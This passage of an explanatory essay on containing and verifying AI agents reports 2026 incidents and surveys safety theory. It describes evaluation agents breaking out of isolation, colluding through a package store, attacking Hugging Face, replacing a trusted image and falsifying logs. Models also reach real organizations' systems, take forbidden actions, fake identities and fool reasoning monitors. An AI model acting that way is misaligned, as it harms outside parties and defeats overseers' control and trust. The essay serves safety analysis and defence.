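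Warning signs had appeared as early as late May, when agents reached the internet through the store and an internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. It blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. The repair had closed only the known routes, so testing still relied on the assumption that there were no others. OpenAI says that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

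OpenAI has since moved high-risk agents into virtual machines, put two separate layers of network isolation around them, and begun isolating, restricting or replacing the services the agents can still reach. It also monitors the agents' written reasoning, and estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate itself, with the benefit of hindsight.

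Extra layers help only if they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most $1/n$, they fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. With $n = 100$, that is one in 10,000. If a flaw in a shared package store defeats both layers, the rate can still be one in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask what the layers have in common.

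The audit also has to be repeated. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It plans to have its own models continually attack its isolation, which can reveal gaps but can't prove there are none.

The office agent's firm can run a simpler test by comparing the bank statement with the payment tool's ledger every evening. The proof established that the amount paid out never exceeds the ledger total. If the bank has paid out 12,400 euros and the ledger shows 9,000, money has left by a route the model omits.

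### Test environments that nobody had sealed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models didn't have to escape the test environment, because it was connected to the internet. According to their instructions they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner providing the environment, had left the connection open.

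Someone could have tried to load a public web page from inside the environment before each test. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of the connections and live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organizations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A spot check of 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. The incidents were still serious. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed and ran.

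The review also rested on a false assumption. It covered transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed a set in which models could also do so. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in that set, at least six months after it happened in January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, treated an April incident as the earliest and complained that it had gone undetected for about three months.

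In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later revised this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the most worrying case, involving Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behaviour didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed this case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

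A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept "the agent will stop if it finds itself outside" as part of a trusted base, or rely on a monitor that uses the agent's account without checking it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to do the following:

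- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model under test try to get out first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment.
- Run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its permitted scope.

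### Boundaries that exist only in the instructions

Testers sometimes connect agents to the internet on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in a 122-run test of seven models on simulated networks. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, and the instructions listed several systems as out of scope. But the instructions didn't cover how the agents could use the internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

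No component here enforced the boundary. To prove that these agents would leave outside systems alone, an engineer would have had to assume that they follow their authorization, which is almost the same as the conclusion.

AISI has measured how often such an assumption fails. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes took out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions to achieve its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

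Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, also overstepped in independent tests. The model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

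OpenAI's own test was more favourable to Astra. It gave each model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether the model went beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Both findings can be correct, because a claim that failures are rare applies only to inputs like those tested. A developer who saw only OpenAI's result might wrongly conclude that Astra always stays within bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

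### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The package store at OpenAI also connected the agents to each other. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached goals that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

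A proof about one agent doesn't automatically cover several. Suppose the firm runs two copies of the office agent, and each copy's payment tool keeps its own ledger. The proof of the cap is correct for each copy, but together they can pay out 20,000 euros in a day, twice the cap. The firm needs one shared ledger that handles one call at a time, and a proof that the cap holds when any number of agents make calls in any order.

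METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Both accounts say that tasks that couldn't be done as intended played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent whose search finds nothing useful inside the interface has more reason to test the interface's limits. A reviewer should therefore check whether the agent can finish its work with the actions it has, especially after an engineer has narrowed the interface to make a proof succeed.

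The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the details may change. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. If an agent can alter its log, the log isn't good evidence that the agent stayed within its interface.

### The running code and the program that checked it

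During the same incident, agents replaced a software image in the package store with their own version under the same trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. Checking only the name would not have revealed the change, but checking the image's cryptographic hash would have, because a hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file and changes when the file does.

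For the office agent, the firm should record the hash of the payment tool when the proof succeeds and compare it with the running copy after every release. It should also send calls that the proof forbids, such as a payment of −5,000 euros, to the live tool and confirm that the tool refuses them. Even if the hashes match, the proof still depends on other software. When Moon and Varshney compiled their verified loop from Dafny into Python, the compiler, the Python interpreter and the code that calls the real model all remained in the trusted base.

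A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Reluplex wasn't strictly guaranteed to be sound on the aircraft networks because it used rounded arithmetic. One remedy is for the verifier to write out every step of its proof so that a second program can check them. Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, the second program can be short and much simpler than the verifier, which makes it easier to trust.

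The engineer can also defeat a sound verifier by accident. Dafny and Lean let an engineer mark a step as assumed and prove it later. Both can list these steps, and a reviewer should read the list. Assumptions can also contradict each other. If a specification assumes in one place that every amount is positive and in another that every amount is negative, any claim follows, including that the cap holds. The reviewer can test for this by running the verifier on the claim that 0 equals 1, under the same assumptions. If the verifier proves it, the original proof is worthless. It also helps to delete the tool's check for positive amounts and confirm that the proof then fails.

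### Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute about it

The most ambitious proposal in this field would make much of this audit part of the definition of a safe system. For Dalrymple and colleagues, a system counts as guaranteed safe only if it meets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit as computation increases.
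3. The world model covers all future effects that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible includes too many outcomes rather than too few.

They compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

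Critics doubt that anyone can meet the third condition. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and that nobody can model things like human biology or behaviour accurately enough for the proof to hold in the physical world. Researchers who favour formal guarantees see a similar problem. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange writes that methods for verifying an agent while it learns either don't scale or assume an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, and that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot learns mostly from the main corridor, then finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the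 forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a guarantee only needs a model of the effects that bear on one specification in one setting, rather than of the whole world. Where the engineer doesn't know what will happen, the model can allow every outcome. The proof of the payment cap works this way, so the engineer doesn't need to predict any emails.

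This reply works for the cap but not for the messages. A model that allows every possible reaction to an email will always include a harmful one, so the verifier would have to reject every email. A less cautious model has to predict how people will respond, and Dickson's objection is strongest against such predictions. The dispute therefore depends on how many of the important harms can be controlled through an interface as narrow as the payment tool.

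The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. If the engineers had thought to include OpenAI's package store, a conservative model of it would have revealed the route to the internet before any agent found it. For Anthropic's tests, an engineer working from the instructions would have modelled a network with no outside connection and proved that it was isolated. The proof would have been correct, but the real network would still have been open, and only someone who inspected the environment itself could have found the error.

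This line of work had produced modest results by 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues count Bengio's research among the guaranteed safe AI agendas, but its safety case of July 2026 lacked a finished algorithm for labelling the training data. Delgrange's paper is a research plan. It identifies one promising method, which accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every plausible world model, but reports that this method still needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general problems. The completed proofs about language-model agents cover much smaller things, such as PocketFlow's 100 lines of code and the Lean gate in front of 43 customer-service tools.

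## Whether to build agents that do not search for failures

The proofs, gates and limits described so far guard against an agent whose search would select a harmful action if it found one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that developers should treat such defences as a fallback and aim mainly to build an agent that doesn't look for ways round its limits.

### The non-adversarial principle

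Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle holds that developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. Under this principle, a developer who wants to keep an agent off the internet first asks how to build an agent that wouldn't go online even if it could, and then cuts the connection anyway. Yudkowsky compares this to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though nobody plans to have a meltdown.

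His reason is that "the agent searches for a way out and finds nothing" is a bad plan unless the developer has thought of every kind of route. OpenAI's repair of its package store failed because it closed only the known routes.

*Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, gives two ways to satisfy the principle. Either the agent's aims in a domain are good enough that nobody would mind its search succeeding there, or the developer doesn't run the search in that domain. Ensuring that a bad search finds nothing is a backup to these.

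Both ways are hard to follow because harmless goals can lead to harmful searches. An agent that considers every way to fetch coffee will also consider ways to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Yudkowsky calls this a major open problem. As a partial guide, he tells developers in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* to ask how to keep each safety measure from setting the agent against its operators.

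### The nearest unblocked strategy

Adding prohibitions one at a time is the approach Yudkowsky trusts least. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI meant to make people happy. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers add a large penalty for that, the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalize all known drugs, it starts to design a new one, and when they penalize giving people any drug by force, it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. Each time, the AI moves to the unpenalized option most similar to the one just forbidden.

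The article says to expect this pattern under three conditions:

1. The agent selects actions by a criterion, such as their consequences, that similar actions also satisfy.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar actions.
3. Nobody can state exactly what they value in that domain.

A list of prohibitions does little to stop a maximizer from causing harm. Suppose 50 of the office agent's 1,000 possible actions are harmful, and all 50 score higher than any harmless one. An agent that picks at random causes harm 5% of the time. If the firm forbids 49 of the 50, the random agent's rate falls to about 0.1%, but the maximizer still picks the remaining harmful action every time.

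Ray's finding that blocking sometimes steers an agent into a different attack may be an example of this substitution.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he largely agreed with the article but doubted that it described a real danger. He doesn't expect sensible developers to try to maximize something while excluding a list of bad solutions, because the plan looks so hopeless to him. He thinks anyone who wants something they can't define has to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents will end up maximizing something anyway.

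### When a proof escapes the problem

The second condition fails in noughts and crosses because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none is strategically equivalent. A proof over every action covers the alternatives in a tool interface in the same way. The office agent could split a payment, change the payee or try a negative amount, but the proof of the cap already covers these substitutes because they all belong to the action type.

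This works only if the specification describes the harm by its effect, such as the total paid out, and every route to that effect passes through the interface. A proof that the agent never calls one payment function would not show that the total paid out stays within a limit if another function also moved money.

Even a good proof covers only the harm it specifies. An agent that can't pay a forger directly may persuade the owner to approve the forger as a payee. A rule against misleading the owner would need a judge to decide what counts as misleading. A rule against particular misleading sentences would start another list of prohibitions.

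Arbital recommends listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The firm's fixed message templates are such a list, short enough for a person to check. Permission to "send helpful messages" would leave the search almost as many actions to choose from as before.

### How errors change as search gets stronger

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and a developer who has fixed one may not have met the others yet. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe four in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. They say these tend to appear roughly in the order below as optimization grows stronger. The office examples are illustrations.

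| Form | Why a high score stops meaning a good result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains random error, so the top scorer is partly lucky | The agent picks a message that is slightly worse than it looks |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but raising the score doesn't advance the goal | Well-run offices have few unread emails, so the agent marks everything as read |
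| Extremal | The score tracks the goal only in the ordinary range | Suppliers like short replies, so the agent sends empty ones |
| Adversarial | Another agent, or something the search itself has produced, manipulates the score | A fraudster learns which phrases the scorer trusts |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is the optimizer's curse, in which the option an agent selects tends to be worth less than its score. In principle, a Bayesian correction removes this bias. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A score of 11 must then mean a value of 1 or 21, and 21 is practically impossible, so the agent can correct the error almost perfectly.

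The correction relies on the agent's assumptions about how values and errors are distributed. A stronger search can find plans that look good because those assumptions are wrong. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior can reliably account for problems with plans that a search has optimized to score well under that prior.

Weak searches may show no sign of the later forms. In the extremal form, the score can work well until the search leaves the ordinary range. In the adversarial form, a manipulator has a reason to wait until testing is over.

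Coding agents already produce failures that look like the extremal form. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies 2,243 recorded runs this way because the agent passed the automatic check with a hollow implementation. But stronger search isn't always harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results suggesting that optimization stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extremely valuable options are more common than extreme scoring errors.

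### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that much of this difficulty comes from a design that developers don't have to use. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who wants to work hard, or one who wants to do whatever his model of her would rate as hard work. At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate any plan involving the gym. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices this and spends his time there. Eventually he may find a meaningless pattern of scribbles that his model of her rates at ten million, which the first boy has no reason to look for.

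The argument has seven steps:

1. Some agents choose plans in order to get the highest possible output from an evaluation procedure.
2. In a rich space of plans, any evaluation procedure that people can write or train will greatly overrate some plans.
3. A capable agent of this kind will find those plans, because they have the highest evaluations.
4. Such an agent is therefore safe only if its evaluations are right about every plan it could conceive, which nobody can ensure.
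5. An agent can instead have values that influence which plans it thinks of and carries out, without aiming for a high evaluation. People seem to work this way.
6. If this second agent can reflect on its own thinking, it will predict that looking for plans that fool its judgement won't bring about what it values, so it won't look for them.
7. Its evaluations therefore need to be good enough only on the plans it actually considers.

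Turner's criticism is about how a finished agent makes decisions, so he doesn't object to using a grader in training. He sketched an agent that values diamonds and starts with an empty plan. It samples five possible changes to the plan from a model that proposes what to try next, adopts the first one it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats this until it can't find an improvement. To build such an agent, he suggested starting from a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds.

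The first four steps fit the earlier results on search, but step 2 is still a conjecture, and it is false for narrow questions such as whether a payment would exceed the cap. Critics of Turner's argument also point out that a grader only has to be good enough that this agent can't find its errors, and that it could have access to the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. The later steps have drawn more criticism.

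### Training is also a search

Training tries out many policies and strengthens the ones that earn reward. If the reward is sometimes wrong, training can select a policy that benefits from the mistakes, even if the finished agent never searches for anything. In one critic's version of the story, the mother accidentally raises a boy who values *challenging* work. He enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades get worse.

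Turner replied that values can survive a lot of damage. A person who loves sweets has thousands of small habits that lead to sweets, and losing one of them changes little. His critics worried more about a wrong value than a missing habit. If the trainer once mistakes a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards the agent for it, the agent may learn to value pictures and then pursue them with all its ability.

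Experiments support the concern about training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing too hard against a learned reward model eventually lowered the true score, both when they trained the policy and when they used best-of-$n$ selection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "true" score came from a second, fixed model that stood in for human judgement, so the results may not carry over exactly to deployed systems.

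Turner also denied that training reliably finds the policy with the best score. He cited distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one and can perform better than if it had trained directly on the data. Direct training must therefore have missed a better policy that the small model could represent. Missing such policies makes extreme exploitation of the reward less likely, but his critics still asked why training would instil the right value instead of one close to it.

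### Comparing plans still selects for errors

Turner accepted that his agent would sometimes choose a plan because it had overrated that plan. He expected the mistakes to be small, as when a person picks the wrong one of three research projects. In Smith and Winkler's case of three equally good options, the highest estimate was only 0.85 standard deviations too high on average.

The critics asked where the three options came from. Suppose the agent has learned to propose only the kind of plan it would rate best out of 1,000 candidates. The best of three such plans is then equivalent to the best of 3,000 candidates, and the agent's estimate for it is about 3.5 standard deviations too high. An observer would see the agent compare only three plans, because most of the selection happened in training.

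An agent can also find errors without meaning to. In another of the critics' examples, an agent that makes diamonds thinks of a cheaper process that adds a few impurities, and has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. As it looks for more savings, it will keep running into borderline cases like this one. Turner answers that this agent wants to get the definition right, whereas an agent that maximizes evaluations would welcome a loophole. Wanting to get it right should make the agent exploit its errors less often, but only where it can recognize them.

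*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum dialogue, argues that choosing actions by their consequences is a simple and effective way to reach goals, so systems that are good at reaching them tend to approximate it. Developers who reward only results may therefore get more of the search that Turner wanted to avoid.

### Why tests can't show that the search is absent

Suppose a developer claims to have trained an agent that never looks for ways round its limits. Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler problem to show how little testing can prove about such a claim. A tester wants a program that prints only 1s forever, and can watch its output but can't understand its code. Some programs of length $L$ print 1s for a long time and then print a 0. Let $BB(L)$ be the largest number of outputs any of them takes to reach its first 0. To be certain about a program of that length,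 the tester has to watch $BB(L)$ outputs, and $BB(L)$ grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

This is a worst case. A tester who understood the code might settle the question at once, but researchers can't yet understand large neural networks that well. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that runs its own search for ways to achieve a goal different from the one its developers trained it on. If it recognized that it was in training, it could behave well until training ended.

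Every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes overstepped its limits, so the agents of 2026 give no reason to assume that the search is absent. That doesn't refute Turner, who never claimed that current training produces the agent he described. But it does mean that a firm still needs the gate even if its agent seems to have good values. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a loosely related proposal, reports no strong reason to believe either that its plan would work or that it wouldn't.

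### Pursuing both aims

Turner makes a plausible case that a capable agent needn't maximize its own evaluations, and his critics show that building such an agent moves much of the problem into training. An exact proof about a narrow interface holds whatever the agent is looking for, so neither argument weakens it. Better motives matter most where no proof applies, as with the office agent's messages, or where a proof's assumption turns out to be false.

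The two aims also reinforce each other. The chance that an agent gets past a barrier is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If it tries in 10% of runs and 1% of those attempts succeed, it gets past the barrier in one run in 1,000. Training that halved the attempts would halve this figure, provided the remaining attempts were no more likely to succeed.

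That proviso fails most easily when developers train the agent on the gate's verdicts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organization FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. An agent that loses reward whenever a judge flags its message may learn to write honest messages, or dishonest ones that the judge misses. The firm can safely penalize attempts to exceed the payment cap, because the ledger check has no such errors for the agent to learn. For messages, the firm needs at least one judge that is not used in training, so that it can find out whether the agent learned to be honest or to get past the training judge.

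A barrier can also lead an agent to search for ways around it. The attack on Hugging Face suggested that agents are more likely to look for a way out when they can't do their task as intended. Giving an agent a permitted way to report that a task is impossible, and rewarding it for using that option honestly, would give it less reason to search while keeping the barrier in place.

Agents that write code or build other agents raise one more problem. In the same Arbital article on safety measures, Yudkowsky points out that an agent that doesn't care about a safety check in its own code will tend to leave the check out of the next version. He concludes that the agent needs some positive motivation to keep it. While the office agent only handles paperwork, its firm can take the simpler option of running the payment check on a machine that the agent can't modify.
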